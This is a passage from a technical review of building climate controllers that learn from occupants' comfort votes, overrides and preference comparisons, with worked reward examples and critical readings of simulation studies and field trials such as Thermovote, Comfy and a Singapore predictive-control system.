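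where e is the cost of energy, n is the number of complaints and λ is the price of one complaint. With λ = 50 cents, the four votes reduce the day's reward by 2 dollars, but the temperature stays the same until the agent tries something else. Suppose it keeps the room one degree cooler for a whole day, which saves 24 × 3 = 72 cents, and gets one complaint instead of four. The reward rises by 0.72 + 3 × 0.50 = 2.22 dollars, so the agent learns to prefer the cooler room. If it gets six complaints, the reward falls by 28 cents.

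This reward penalizes "too hot" and "too cold" votes equally, so the agent has to find out by trial whether a warmer or cooler room brings fewer complaints. The size of the penalty also limits how much the occupant can influence the result. At 50 cents per complaint, saving 72 cents justifies one extra complaint a day but not two.

Finally, the votes can train a model of the person's comfort. A simple model gives the probability that a vote at temperature T will be "too hot" rather than "too cold":

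$$P(\text{too hot} \mid T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(T - m)}}$$

At the temperature m, both votes are equally likely, so the controller can use m as its setpoint. The parameter a determines how sharply the vote probabilities change around m. With a = 2 per degree, the value of m that best fits the four votes is about 21.9 °C. The probabilities of a "too hot" vote at the four temperatures are then 0.15, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. They add up to 3, the number of "too hot" votes the occupant cast.

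The setpoint hardly changes because the warm afternoon accounts for the complaints in the model. If the occupant had cast all four votes at 22 °C, the same model would have given an m of about 21.45 °C, close to the result of the simple setpoint rule.

| Use of the votes | What changes overnight | Temperature the controller then aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Move the setpoint | Setpoint falls from 22 to 21.5 °C | 21.5 °C |
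| Move the comfort target | Target falls from 22 to 21.5 °C | 21 °C, or 20.5 °C if electricity costs twice as much |
| Charge for complaints | The day's reward is 2 dollars lower | 22 °C, until the agent has tried alternatives |
| Train a comfort model | Estimated preference becomes 21.9 °C | 21.9 °C |

The comfort model uses the most information but also depends on the most assumptions. Four votes are too few to estimate both m and a, and the model would be wrong if the occupant had felt hot from a brisk walk back from lunch.

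### Why TAMER does not transfer directly

A designer could also give the votes to a TAMER agent and count every complaint as disapproval. But comfort votes are delayed and incomplete, and TAMER is designed for what Knox, Stone and Breazeal call a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of behaviour.

Occupants vote on the temperature, which the controller's latest action may not have affected. In the sunny office, the heater had been off for much of the afternoon. A TAMER agent would record the three votes as disapproval of leaving the heater off, and might turn it on. Using the direction of the vote (too hot or too cold) would prevent this mistake, but the agent would still try to attribute the sun's warmth to a heating decision.

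When heating did cause the problem, the responsible action may be an hour old or more. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the simplest equation for a room's temperature:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, R is the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow, and Q is the heat from the heating system, the sun, people and equipment. After a sudden change in heating, the temperature moves 63.2% of the way to its new level in one time constant, τ = RC.

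Real rooms have more than one time constant. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2021) models a small private office with separate temperatures for the air and for the heavier materials around it. The model's values imply a time constant of about 15 minutes for the air and about six days for the heavier materials, so an occupant may feel warm partly because of heat those materials absorbed days earlier.

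TAMER's credit formula can be adapted to this delay. In a room with a single time constant, the effect of past heating on the current temperature shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/τ) after a time t. A heating decision that lasted from tᵢ to tᵢ₋₁ before the vote should then get the share

$$c_i = e^{-t_{i-1}/\tau} - e^{-t_i/\tau}$$

With a time constant of one hour and a decision every ten minutes, the latest decision gets about 15% of the credit. The last six decisions get 63%, and the other 37% goes to decisions more than an hour old. This makes more physical sense than crediting the last half-second, but each vote now gives very little information about any single decision. The formula also divides up only the heating system's effect, so the controller needs a model of the room to separate that effect from the sun's.

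Thermal lag also means that the controller often has to act before anyone is there to judge. *Model Predictive HVAC Control with Online Occupancy Model* (2014) notes that the lag limits how far a controller can let the temperature drift while a building is empty. To have an office warm at nine, the heating may have to start at six. An occupant who arrives to a comfortable room has no reason to think about that decision. A TAMER agent can be myopic because its trainer looks ahead, but here the controller has to look ahead itself. It therefore makes more sense for the controller to learn which temperatures people like and plan how to reach them.

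Silence is also harder to interpret. Suppose that in 100 hours an occupant is out for 50, comfortable for 35 and uncomfortable for 15, and votes in only three of the uncomfortable hours. The controller observes 97 silent hours, but the occupant is comfortable in only 35 of them (36%). An occupancy sensor would let it discard the 50 empty hours. The occupant would then be comfortable in 35 of the remaining 47 silent hours (74%), but the controller still couldn't tell which 12 were uncomfortable. A TAMER agent would ignore silence and so avoid misreading it, but would learn from only three of the 100 hours.

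Even a clear vote can conflict with the occupant's stated preference. Two of the three discomfort reports from the Indiana house came when both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C. According to *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), this matched the user's stated temperature preference at the time.

### Charging the controller for discomfort

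In Lee and colleagues' simulated office, the controller loses 100 points for every ten-minute step in which the occupant feels hot or cold, and another 200 if the room is below 20 or above 30 °C. While the room is occupied, it also loses 0.00001 times the square of the heating or cooling power in watts, which comes to 10 points per step at 1,000 watts. One uncomfortable step therefore carries the same penalty as ten steps at that power. The researchers chose these figures by hand.

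The simulated occupant arrives at a random time between eight and nine in the morning, leaves at a random time between four and seven, and feels cold, comfortable or hot with probabilities that depend on the air temperature. These probabilities come from an earlier statistical model of office workers' preferences, and comfort is most likely at about 22 °C. The researchers derived the weather patterns from 31 days in July in Indiana.

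The agent observes only the air temperature, the time and whether anyone is in the room. It uses an actor-critic method with two neural networks. Lee and colleagues compared it with a myopic controller that tries to keep the room at 22 °C and knows the full state of the building and the weather. Over 5,000 simulated days, the agent performed about as well as this controller on energy and comfort, despite having less information. Lee and colleagues conclude that the learned policy outperformed other methods, but these results do not support that claim.

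The agent's training was also much easier than it would be in a real office. The simulated occupant is present for about nine hours a day, so the reward includes about 54 daily reports of how it feels. A person would have to answer a question every ten minutes to give the same information. Lee and colleagues recognise that their method works offline because they have a model of the whole system, and say that a real installation would need a live voting interface.

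Liang and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic signal, the simulated occupant's thermostat overrides. Their reinforcement-learning controller responds to changing electricity prices and predicts when people will be home. It has to learn from the overrides instead of using a predefined comfort setting. The researchers code each override as −1 or 1, depending on its direction, and no override as 0.

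A four-hour buffer with decaying weights deals with delay, so that an override affects more than the step at which it arrives and recent entries count most. If the weights halved every hour, the four hours would get 53, 27, 13 and 7% of the total, starting with the most recent. A window of hours suits a room far better than the fraction of a second that TAMER uses. But fixed weights don't distinguish discomfort caused by the heating from discomfort caused by the weather.

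The controller also receives a small bonus when the occupant doesn't override it. The bonus gives the controller something to learn from during the many hours without feedback, but it treats silence as mild approval. As a result, it rewards whatever the controller does while the occupant is out, and it rewards the wrong temperature when the occupant is home and uncomfortable but doesn't bother to change it.

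The simulated occupant has a comfort range, so Liang and colleagues could measure discomfort that never led to an override. They compared their controller with a rule-based one and with an optimiser that had perfect forecasts.

| Controller | Share of occupied time outside the comfort range |
|---|---|
| Learning from overrides | 10.24% |
| Rule-based | 3.13% |
| Optimiser with perfect forecasts | 0% |

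For someone who is at home and awake for ten hours a day, 10.24% is about an hour of discomfort and 3.13% is about 19 minutes. No real controller can match an optimiser that knows the future, so its result mainly shows that the building could have stayed comfortable throughout. The comparison with the rule-based controller is more worrying, because learning from feedback left the occupant uncomfortable more than three times as often on this measure, although Liang and colleagues report that it reduced energy costs.

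They also varied how readily the simulated occupant complained. The measured total cost fell when the occupant complained less readily. This does not show that the controller served the quieter occupant better, because a person who seldom complains may be just as uncomfortable as one who often does. A controller of this kind can therefore achieve a lower measured cost just because occupants stay silent. Anyone comparing two such systems by total cost would need to know that the occupants were equally willing to complain.

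### Comparing one day with the next

An occupant may find it easier to say which of two days was better than to put a price on discomfort. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, built a controller that needs only this comparison from the occupant. The controller uses MPC to minimise heating costs within a permitted temperature range. Each day, a separate algorithm adjusts two settings: the daytime lower temperature limit, between 20 and 26 °C, and the heating price above which that limit drops to 20 °C.

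The algorithm assumes that each day has a hidden value J for the occupant. The probability that the occupant prefers today to yesterday depends on the difference between the two days' values, by the same formula that Ji and Chen used to compare moments in a video game. The algorithm considers every sufficiently smooth function J that fits the occupant's answers reasonably well. It then picks the settings that give the largest improvement over yesterday under the most favourable of these functions. If the result disappoints, the occupant's next answer rules out some of the functions. The algorithm also accounts for the average outdoor temperature, so that answers from a mild day don't distort its estimates for a cold one.

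Wang and colleagues tested this in a two-month simulation of a commercial building with a single heating zone. Their baseline held the room at 22 °C during working hours and 19 °C otherwise. The algorithm cut heating costs by up to 18.6% for an occupant who cared only about the bill, and improved the comfort score by up to 23% for one who cared only about comfort. A version that ignored the outdoor temperature did worse than the baseline in several of its eight runs with the second occupant.

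The second occupant's discomfort consists of two parts:

$$d = \overline{\text{PPD}} + 100\,\big[\,T_{\text{in}} - (T_{\text{out}} + 20)\,\big]^2$$

The first part is the average percentage of dissatisfied people that the PMV formula predicts. The second is meant to reflect that people dress more warmly in cold weather and then accept a cooler room. Taken literally, it sets the ideal indoor temperature at 10 °C when the outdoor average is −10 °C, and at 30 °C when the outdoor average is 10 °C. A one-degree deviation from that ideal adds 100 points, as much as the first part would add if everybody were dissatisfied.

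After training, the algorithm set the lower limit higher on milder days. Wang and colleagues point out that this agrees with the idea that people adapt to the weather, but the algorithm was recovering a preference they had written into the simulated occupant. The experiment is good evidence that a controller can learn a hidden preference from daily comparisons, but it doesn't show that people have this preference or that they would be 23% more comfortable. The simulated occupant also answered every evening for two months, while the residents of the Indiana house sent three reports in one month.

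*Human-in-the-loop* (2025) used comparisons between two room temperatures to steer a simulated building. The simulated occupant is always typing in sweatpants, a T-shirt and shoes or sandals, and its preferences follow the PMV formula with random errors. Over 20 runs, the controller brought the average temperature close to the formula's optimum, provided that the researchers tuned its step sizes carefully. The random errors test whether the method tolerates inconsistent answers, but they do not include the systematic ways in which real votes depart from PMV.

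### Personal comfort models

A personal comfort model predicts how one individual will feel under given conditions. Auffenberg, Snow and colleagues, in *A comfort-based approach to smart heating and air conditioning*, start with a general model and adapt it to a user's feedback over time. They then use its predictions in a controller that minimises energy consumption. The main difficulty is collecting enough feedback without annoying the user.

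Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, tried to reduce the number of questions put to occupants. Their data came from 58 people who each spent a working day in a test room in Singapore. Every half hour, the researchers changed the air speed and the temperature, which ranged from 24 to 28 °C. They asked the participants three times in each half hour whether they wanted it cooler, warmer or unchanged, and collected 1,563 usable answers.

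The researchers then built a simulation of the room. At each step, it selects recorded data for six people under conditions close to those in the simulated room. Several models, trained on different parts of the data, predict each person's vote. When their predictions differ, the actual vote would be informative, and only then does the system look up the recorded vote, as a substitute for asking the person. This approach is called active learning.

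The controller uses the answers to update a comfort model that takes the person's identity as an input. For each person, it finds the temperatures at which "no change" is the most likely answer. It then chooses the temperature that suits the most people. If there is a tie, it chooses the warmest one to save cooling energy.

Active learning matched the accuracy of a model trained on all the answers while using 69% of them. Over a simulated year, the version with active learning used 4.6% less cooling energy than a fixed setpoint of 27 °C with a strong fan. The version without active learning used 3.5% less than the fixed setpoint. Both versions settled on 27.9 °C after about five weeks. Before that, an average of 98.3% of occupants were satisfied with active learning and 99.5% without it.

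These satisfaction rates are weaker evidence than they appear. An occupant counts as satisfied if the comfort model predicts they are more likely than not to be comfortable. The same model chose the setpoint, so its errors affect both the decision and the score. For example, if the model wrongly predicted that everyone would be comfortable at 27.9 °C, it would select that temperature and the satisfaction rate would be 100%.

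Recorded votes also don't change in response to what the controller does. During the first week, the setpoint moved between 24.5 and 28 °C while the model was still learning. People in the room might have complained about the changes themselves, or stopped answering. The 31% saving is still useful evidence of how many recorded answers were redundant, because real people gave those answers.

Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used data from wearable sensors to predict comfort between votes. The sensors had recorded heart rate, skin temperature and nearby air temperature during the everyday activities of 14 people, who had also reported whether they wanted it cooler, warmer or unchanged. The researchers combined these data with weather data and trained a separate model for each person.

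The models predicted votes correctly about 70% of the time on average, with individual results between 39% and 93%. The most accurate model had a kappa score of zero, meaning its predictions matched the votes no better than chance, given how often each answer occurred. If someone nearly always votes "no change", a model can be accurate by predicting that every time, but it will miss the few moments when the controller should act.

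Ihianle and colleagues then used these models as the reward for three learning controllers. Each controller could shift the temperature by up to five degrees in either direction, in whole steps. Its reward was

$$R = w_c\,p_{\text{no change}} - w_a\,|a| - w_s\,[\text{action changed}] - w_e\,E$$

The first term is the predicted probability that the person will be content after the action a. The others penalise large actions, frequent changes of action and estimated energy use. Using a prediction removes the need for a vote at every step, but the controller is now rewarded for predicted contentment, which benefits the person only where the model is right.

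A myopic controller had the highest average predicted probability of comfort, 0.70. Q-learning reached 0.67 and chose "no change" 98% of the time. A version of Q-learning with a neural network reached 0.68 and intervened far more often. When the researchers compared the controllers' actions with the votes people had cast, Q-learning matched 69% of them, the most of the three. But with the three kinds of vote weighted equally, its match rate was only 33%, which a controller would also get by always choosing "no change".

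The myopic controller's success is weak evidence of how well it would heat a real building. The dataset contained no measurements of room temperature, thermostat settings or energy consumption, so the researchers applied each action to a substitute for the temperature and evaluated the result at the next step. Without the slow response of a real room, a controller gains much less from looking ahead. Ihianle and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of energy savings or of control over a physical heating system.

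### When the designer also writes the occupant

A simulation can answer some questions better than a field trial. Researchers can run the same week with two controllers, measure discomfort that the occupant never reports, and let an agent make mistakes without affecting real people. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) describes a building controller from 2007 that outperformed two alternatives only after a couple of simulated years of training. If a method fails even with a simulated occupant who is consistent and always answers, there is little reason to install it.

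Success is harder to interpret, because the designer decides what the simulated occupant likes, when it gives feedback and how it makes mistakes. The vehicle study mentions a 2014 simulation in which the tenant responds immediately to any discomfort, and concedes that this "might seem unrealistic". An algorithm that assumes prompt complaints will do well with such a tenant, but the result can't show how many complaints a real tenant would make, how long they would wait, or whether they would change their clothes, open a window or give up on the app instead.

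More elaborate simulated occupants do not automatically solve this problem. In *adaPARL*, Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023) test a learning system in a simulated smart home and call it an open question how to model people whose behaviour and preferences change. They represent such changes as random moves between states, with probabilities that the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore can't rely on a fixed routine, but the designer still has to choose the states. Other researchers have asked language models to play the occupant. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews this work and finds that it depends on uncalibrated assumptions about how well generated answers reflect people's thermal preferences.

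Petre reduced the designer's influence by fitting a simulated user to 49 field trials with a climate system. The trials were used to estimate how likely people are to act when they are uncomfortable, whether they then change the temperature, the blower or the vent, and which value they choose. Petre checked the simulated user against trials it had not been fitted to. This is a stronger basis than a formula the designer finds reasonable, because the model could have failed to match real behaviour. But the people in the trials were responding to the climate system they had at the time, and they might act differently once a controller starts learning from them.

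## Field trials: votes that move setpoints in occupied buildings

Field trials replace simulated occupants with real ones, but the weather and the number of people change from week to week, and occupants usually know that someone is testing a new system. Most trials have also been small. *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2017) lists five earlier university projects that tested voting systems on real occupants. The largest single test had 87 participants and lasted three hours.

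### Thermovote

In *Thermovote*, Erickson and Cerpa (2012) used votes sent from a phone or a website to control the heating in part of a university building in California. The 39 participants were everyone who worked in an administrative office and a graduate laboratory, which together had seven heating zones. They rated how warm they felt from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot).

Every ten minutes, the system averages the latest votes over everyone who has voted that day. It counts people who have been silent for those ten minutes as neutral, so if ten people have voted that day but only one has voted in the last ten minutes, at −3, the mean is −0.3. The system then runs the PMV formula backwards to find the change in air temperature that would cancel the reported discomfort, and adjusts the setpoint by that amount. It does this only if the room has reached its current setpoint. Without this condition,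 people who kept voting "cold" while the room was still warming up would push the setpoint higher every ten minutes.

In the first week of the winter trial, Erickson and Cerpa kept the building's fixed setpoints and collected votes. They used these votes to calculate a correction for each time of day, and in the second week they ran the corrected schedule without responding to new votes. For the next three weeks, the system responded to votes as they arrived. The office workers answered a survey after each stage.

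| Office workers who | Fixed setpoints | Schedule learned from the first week | Live votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt neutral | 0% | 19% | 67% |
| Were satisfied or somewhat satisfied | 25% | 67% | 100% |

The learned schedule made one office zone too warm, probably because conditions had changed since the week of the votes. Live voting could correct for such changes.

The differences are large, but the percentages are consistent with only about a dozen replies per survey, and the three methods ran in a fixed order. Participants also knew when their votes had an effect, and a sense of control can itself make people more satisfied. One laboratory kept the live system for five months, after which 80% of its occupants were satisfied or somewhat satisfied. Yet many of them still felt too warm or too cold (47% in the paper's text, 62% in its table).

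The live system used 10.1% less energy than the fixed setpoints, comparing about a week of operation with similar days from the building's records. On average, the office became 1.2 °C warmer and the laboratory 1.8 °C cooler. Erickson and Cerpa suggest that part of the saving came from neighbouring rooms exchanging less heat once their temperatures were closer. If only the office had taken part, the votes would probably have increased energy use.

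Votes also helped find broken equipment. One afternoon, a sudden increase in "warm" votes from the laboratory led the researchers to a ventilation unit that had stopped accepting new setpoints. A program that could only change the setpoint would have kept lowering it without effect.

### An immediate response to each vote

In *Control for the People*, Baker and Hoyt describe Comfy, a commercial system developed by their employer, Building Robotics. When an office worker clicks "Cool My Space", the system sends cool air into the zone for ten minutes, with a strong flow for the first two. "Warm My Space" does the same with warm air if the ventilation unit has a heating coil, and otherwise reduces the flow of cool air. If someone in the same zone makes the opposite request, the system stops the current one.

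Comfy also uses the requests to build a daily schedule for each zone. It starts with a wide gap between the temperatures at which heating and cooling come on. Generally, requests for warmth raise the heating setpoint and requests for cool air lower the cooling setpoint. Zones with few requests keep a wide gap and use less energy.

The burst of air gives people a reason to vote and lets them feel the effect within minutes, but it also makes their votes harder to interpret. In conference rooms, people requested cool air much more often than warm air, and Baker and Hoyt suspect that some of them wanted ventilation. If so, the learned schedule would make the room colder when people only wanted fresh air.

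Baker and Hoyt analysed requests from 16 sites in the United States and India. On average, people asked for warmth at 21.8 °C and for cooling at 23.3 °C. The data are good evidence that people will use a system like Comfy in ordinary offices, but Baker and Hoyt did not compare energy use or comfort with and without it. The savings they cite come from research on wider setpoint ranges, in which raising the cooling setpoint from 22.2 to 25 °C reduced heating and cooling energy by an average of 27%. A building manager could make that change without collecting votes. The votes would mainly help to identify the rooms where people object.

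### Why operators heat and cool too much

At the University of California, Davis, people could vote through a website and later an app called TherMOOstat, but facilities staff decided how to respond. *TherMOOstat* (2016) argues that such a programme can last only if participation is meaningful to occupants and useful to the people who run the buildings. The Davis programme collected 12,000 votes from more than 100 buildings in 23 months, or about five votes per building per month.

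Three staff members, together working the equivalent of one full-time job, checked for new votes every hour of the working day. They checked each vote against the room's temperature, setpoint, airflow and equipment. About a dozen times, they found a valve or damper stuck open or closed. In one basement classroom, 31 people sent 43 reports over 79 days, many complaining of heat. Staff found that someone had reprogrammed the ventilation incorrectly after a repair, so three of its four units supplied too little air. Reports of heat declined after staff corrected the programming.

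Other cases needed an explanation instead of a repair. When people in the same zone repeatedly sent opposite votes, which a fixed voting rule would have treated only as a tie, staff told them that they shared one temperature control and suggested ways to adapt.

Sanguinetti and colleagues explain that facilities departments may have little incentive to save energy. Complaints add to their workload, and managers sometimes use complaints to evaluate them. An operator can therefore benefit from overcooling a building in summer or running the system for longer hours, while the university pays the bill. Such an operator gives very little weight to saving energy and a lot to avoiding complaints. A controller trained on the operator's overrides would learn the same priorities.

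The votes suggest that this caution had gone too far, and that operators trying to prevent complaints about heat can cause complaints about cold, and vice versa. "Cold" and "chilly" votes made up a larger share in the warmer parts of the year, and "hot" and "warm" votes in the cooler parts. The voters were not a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect on a campus that overcools in summer and overheats in winter.

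Overrides can also outlast their purpose. Staff at Davis checked for manually fixed setpoints that were no longer appropriate and released them. If an operator fixes a setpoint at 20 °C to deal with one complaint and forgets about it for three months, a program that treats every hour under the override as a new instruction would count this decision more than 2,000 times.

Sanguinetti and colleagues had no measurements of the campus programme's energy savings, because many buildings did not meter heating and cooling separately and the changes were usually too small to show up in a whole building's consumption. A related project let votes change setpoints automatically in the energy conservation team's own 322-square-metre office, with preliminary savings of up to 30%. The office was unusually favourable for the test because its occupants' job was to save energy. Across the campus, votes were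 too sparse for automatic control, and not voting was too ambiguous to use as feedback.

### The voting rule in Singapore

Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning*, fed occupants' votes directly into a predictive controller. They tested it in an 11-zone, 850-square-metre space in a commercial building in Singapore, which operated from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays. Occupants scanned a code with their phones and chose "too cold", "OK" or "too hot". The paper doesn't state how many people used the space or how long the trial lasted.

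The controller minimises this cost over its forecast:

$$J = \sum_k \left[ w_{\text{cool}}\,\frac{Q_k}{\text{COP}} + w_{\text{PMV}}\,(\text{PMV}_k - \text{PMV}_{\text{ref}})^2 + w_\epsilon\,\epsilon_k^2 \right]$$

Q is the cooling power, COP is the amount of cooling per unit of electricity, and ε measures how far a plan goes outside the permitted limits. The votes change only the comfort target, PMV_ref. The weights stay fixed, so the controller always makes the same trade-off between electricity use and distance from the target.

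The system tallies votes every 18 minutes, which limits it to about three changes an hour. This prevents a burst of clicks from moving the target several times before the room has time to respond.

The system considers a setpoint change only if at least 20% of the people estimated to be in the zone have voted. In a zone with 20 people, that is at least four votes, so one or two persistent voters can't control the temperature for everyone. The threshold offers less protection in small groups, since a single vote is enough when there are five people in the zone.

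One side must also clearly outweigh the other. In Sreenivasan and colleagues' example, "too hot" votes must be more than double the "too cold" votes, so five against two would lower the target, but four against two would leave it unchanged. This keeps the target from moving back and forth when opinion is divided. On a literal reading of the example, however, three "OK" votes and one "too hot" vote would also lower the target in a zone of 20, because "OK" votes count toward the 20% threshold but not against the change.

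Each successful vote moves the target by 0.2 on the PMV scale, and the target can't go beyond −0.5 or +0.5. For lightly dressed people at desks, a change of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.6 °C, and 0.5 to about 1.5 °C. The small step limits the effect of any one mistaken vote. The limits stop a majority from pushing the target further after three successful votes in the same direction, where the PMV formula predicts that about 10% of people will be dissatisfied.

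The system also makes no changes if nobody has voted in the past hour, or during quiet periods such as lunch, when the few people present may not be typical. Not voting therefore doesn't count as a vote for neutral. Sreenivasan and colleagues don't describe any rule that returns the target to zero, so if one group lowers it to −0.5 and then leaves, the next group may have to vote it back up.

### The 12% energy reduction

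Energy consumption in Singapore was about 12% lower on "feedback days" than on similar "non-feedback days". A feedback day was any occupied day with at least one "too hot" or "too cold" vote. The comparison is therefore between days with and without complaints, not between buildings with and without the voting system. A day counted as a feedback day even if its only vote fell short of the 20% threshold and changed nothing.

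The lower energy consumption is also odd. Most votes were "too hot", and the rule lowers the target when such votes are in the majority. This requires more cooling, which should increase energy use, so something else probably explains the result.

Lower occupancy is a likely cause. Sreenivasan and colleagues matched the days by a score that gave 60% of the weight to carbon dioxide, as a sign of how many people were present, and 20% each to outdoor temperature and sunshine. Carbon dioxide was still slightly lower on feedback days. Fewer people give off less heat and moisture, so the air conditioning has less to remove. The score left out outdoor humidity, although drying the air takes a lot of energy in Singapore's climate.

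The researchers acknowledge that occupancy may account for part of the difference, but they still conclude that following requests used no extra energy. The data don't establish this, because lower occupancy could have masked an increase of several percent. Switching the voting rule on and off on randomly chosen days would give a much better estimate of its effect on energy use.

The indoor temperature moved in the direction that people had requested in 82.4% of cases. This suggests that the controller responded, but the temperature would sometimes have moved that way without a vote. The average PMV target stayed close to zero, which Sreenivasan and colleagues take as support for the PMV formula. However, the target could never move further than 0.5 and moved only when enough people voted, so an average near zero may mean that most tallies produced no change.

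### Learning a comfort model from votes

In *An Occupant-participatory Approach for Thermal Comfort Enhancement and Energy Conservation in Buildings*, Lam, Yuan and Wang used votes to train a model of each person instead of moving the setpoint directly. The model adds up the heat a person's body produces and the heat it loses. Heat production depends on age, sex, height and weight, and falls after the person comes in and sits down. Heat loss depends on the indoor temperature and on the outdoor temperature, a rough guide to what the person is wearing. The votes determine the model's remaining coefficients. The system then looks for the setpoint that suits the whole group, so people don't have to keep voting.

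Lam and colleagues first tested this on 87 students during a three-hour lecture in Hong Kong. They kept the room at its usual setpoint of 21.5 °C for one hour, then, after a break, let the models control the setpoint for another hour. The share of students who were comfortable peaked at about 40% with the fixed setpoint and stayed above 80% with the models.

The order of the two sessions makes this comparison nearly useless. It was 31.4 °C outside, and 25 of the students gave the hottest possible rating when they arrived. An hour later, after they had been sitting in an air-conditioned room, the models set a slightly higher temperature than before. A warmer room can't have made students feel less hot, so the time they had spent indoors probably explains much of the improvement.

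A second test in a commercial office is more informative. Thirteen people in one room voted for five working days at a fixed 22 °C and for another five with the models in control. The share of votes within one point of neutral rose from about 55% to 89%. People voted five or six times a day on average, which gave the models far more data than a campus building at Davis would have.

The office setpoint averaged 1.75 °C higher under the models. Lam and colleagues calculated an energy saving of 18% from the building's operating logs, assuming that conditions were otherwise the same in both periods. The higher setpoint makes a saving plausible, but the exact figure depends on this assumption.

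The systems differ in how much of their behaviour came from a fixed response and how much they learned:

| System | Fixed response to votes | What the system learned from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Thermovote, live control | New setpoint from the average vote | Nothing |
| Thermovote, learned schedule | None | A temperature correction for each time of day |
| Comfy | Ten minutes of warmer or cooler air | A daily setpoint schedule for each zone |
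| TherMOOstat, campus programme | None, because staff decided | Nothing |
| Singapore | Shift of 0.2 in the PMV target | Nothing |
| Hong Kong | None | A comfort model for each person |

A fixed rule adapts to people, because the setpoint stays where their votes have moved it, but it responds to the same votes in the same way after five months as on the first day. The learning systems could predict what people would want, but they risked relying on old votes, as Thermovote's second week showed. None of them used reinforcement learning with votes as the reward.

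### Savings depend on the starting temperature

Following votes reportedly saved energy in both the California and Hong Kong trials. Jung and Jazizadeh, in *Energy Saving Potentials of Integrating Personal Thermal Comfort Models*, found a median saving of 20% across earlier studies of comfort-driven control. They warn that savings aren't guaranteed. In one field study of single-person rooms, energy use increased in a room whose occupant wanted more conditioning than the usual setpoint provided.

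One simulation they cite shows why. Following people's preferences used 2.1% less energy than a fixed setpoint of 22.5 °C, but 6.1% more than a fixed setpoint of 24 °C. The difference came from the choice of baseline, since the occupants' preferences were the same in both comparisons.

Most of the studies that Jung and Jazizadeh reviewed considered warm Mediterranean climates, where buildings are often too cold in summer. Votes in these buildings show that people would accept a higher temperature, and raising it saves energy. The fixed 22 °C in the Hong Kong office left similar room to save energy. A building that already saves energy by leaving its occupants uncomfortable would probably use more once it followed their votes.

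### A month with a learning controller at home

The 2025 trial in the Indiana house used reinforcement learning, but the controller did not learn from the three discomfort reports the occupants sent in 30 days. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold.

The controller recalibrated itself at about this time, in response to measured temperatures, not the complaint. On the first day, it updated its settings every two hours and raised its weight on temperature from about zero to one, after which the weight increased more slowly. The other two reports came in the middle of the month, when the house was at the requested 18 °C, so a controller that measures discomfort as distance from the requested temperature would not have recorded a problem.

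Mulayim and colleagues also used the PMV formula to estimate the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied.

| Controller | Average indoor temperature | Predicted dissatisfied | Energy saving | Saving at the same indoor–outdoor difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint | 19.9 °C | 7.3% | – | – |
| Predictive control | 19.1 °C | 9.9% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.3 °C | 14% | 20.9% | 8.0% |

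The predicted dissatisfaction has limited value as a measure of comfort because the researchers assumed the same clothing and activity for all three controllers, so it depends only on indoor temperature. The fixed setpoint scored best, although it kept the house slightly warmer than the 19.5 °C the occupants had requested on average.

The last column excludes savings that came from letting the house get colder, which made up more than half of the learning controller's apparent savings. After this adjustment, predictive control saved more than the learning controller, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trials also took place in different winters, with predictive and fixed control tested in 2022–23 and the learning controller in 2025.

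### Overrides in recent deployments

Occupants can interfere with a learning controller even when it doesn't learn from them. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues trained a controller on a simulation of an occupied house near Madrid, then ran it in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, 2026). Every half hour, it set the temperature of the heating water and opened or closed the valves for each zone. The occupants chose a comfort range for each zone and could change it. The controller used these ranges but did not update its policy during the trial.

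The controller kept the house within the chosen ranges most of the time, with brief peaks of less than 1 °C above the limit in one zone. The researchers did not compare it with another controller in the real house, and the mild, sunny weather made heating easier than in midwinter.

Underfloor heating responds slowly, and Manjavacas and colleagues found that occupants didn't always allow for this. If a room did not warm up soon after they raised the setting, they could raise it again, which could cause unnecessary heating and interfere with the controller's planned heating. The researchers had explained the delay to the occupants, but found it hard to get them to follow the advice consistently.

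The delay in floor heating is a serious problem for any program that learns from overrides. Suppose someone who wants 21 °C sets the thermostat to 21, feels no change after half an hour, and raises it to 22 and then 23. A learner that used only the last setting would record a preference for 23 °C. One that counted each change as a separate vote would record three requests for warmth, although the person had one preference and was impatient. The learner would need a model of the floor's delay to distinguish impatience from a change in preference.

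*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system in which operators have a different role. Since September 2026, a reinforcement-learning agent has proposed valve positions for 104 heating and cooling units, while the hotel's existing controls still set them. The agent's reward combines temperature error, energy use and valve movement, with no term for guests' complaints or operators' judgments. An operator can promote the agent to active control. Software can also promote it if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, and demotes it if the measured rate reaches 60%.

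So the operator decides whether the agent may act, but does not teach it what to do. The newer version of the agent learns each night from recorded valve positions and their results. If an operator changed a valve by hand, the agent could learn how the room responded, but the reward would not reflect the operator's judgment that the earlier position was wrong.

Some agents learn from occupants more directly. Park and Nagy's HVACLearn (2020) uses occupancy, room temperature and "hot" or "cold" votes to learn when to change a thermostat's setpoint. *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning*, by Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues, describes an agent that learns in a similar way from people's thermostat changes. Both groups tested their agents on simulated occupants, so neither study shows how the agents would handle impatient adjustments like those in the Madrid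 house.

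## Surveys and logs: how reliably people report

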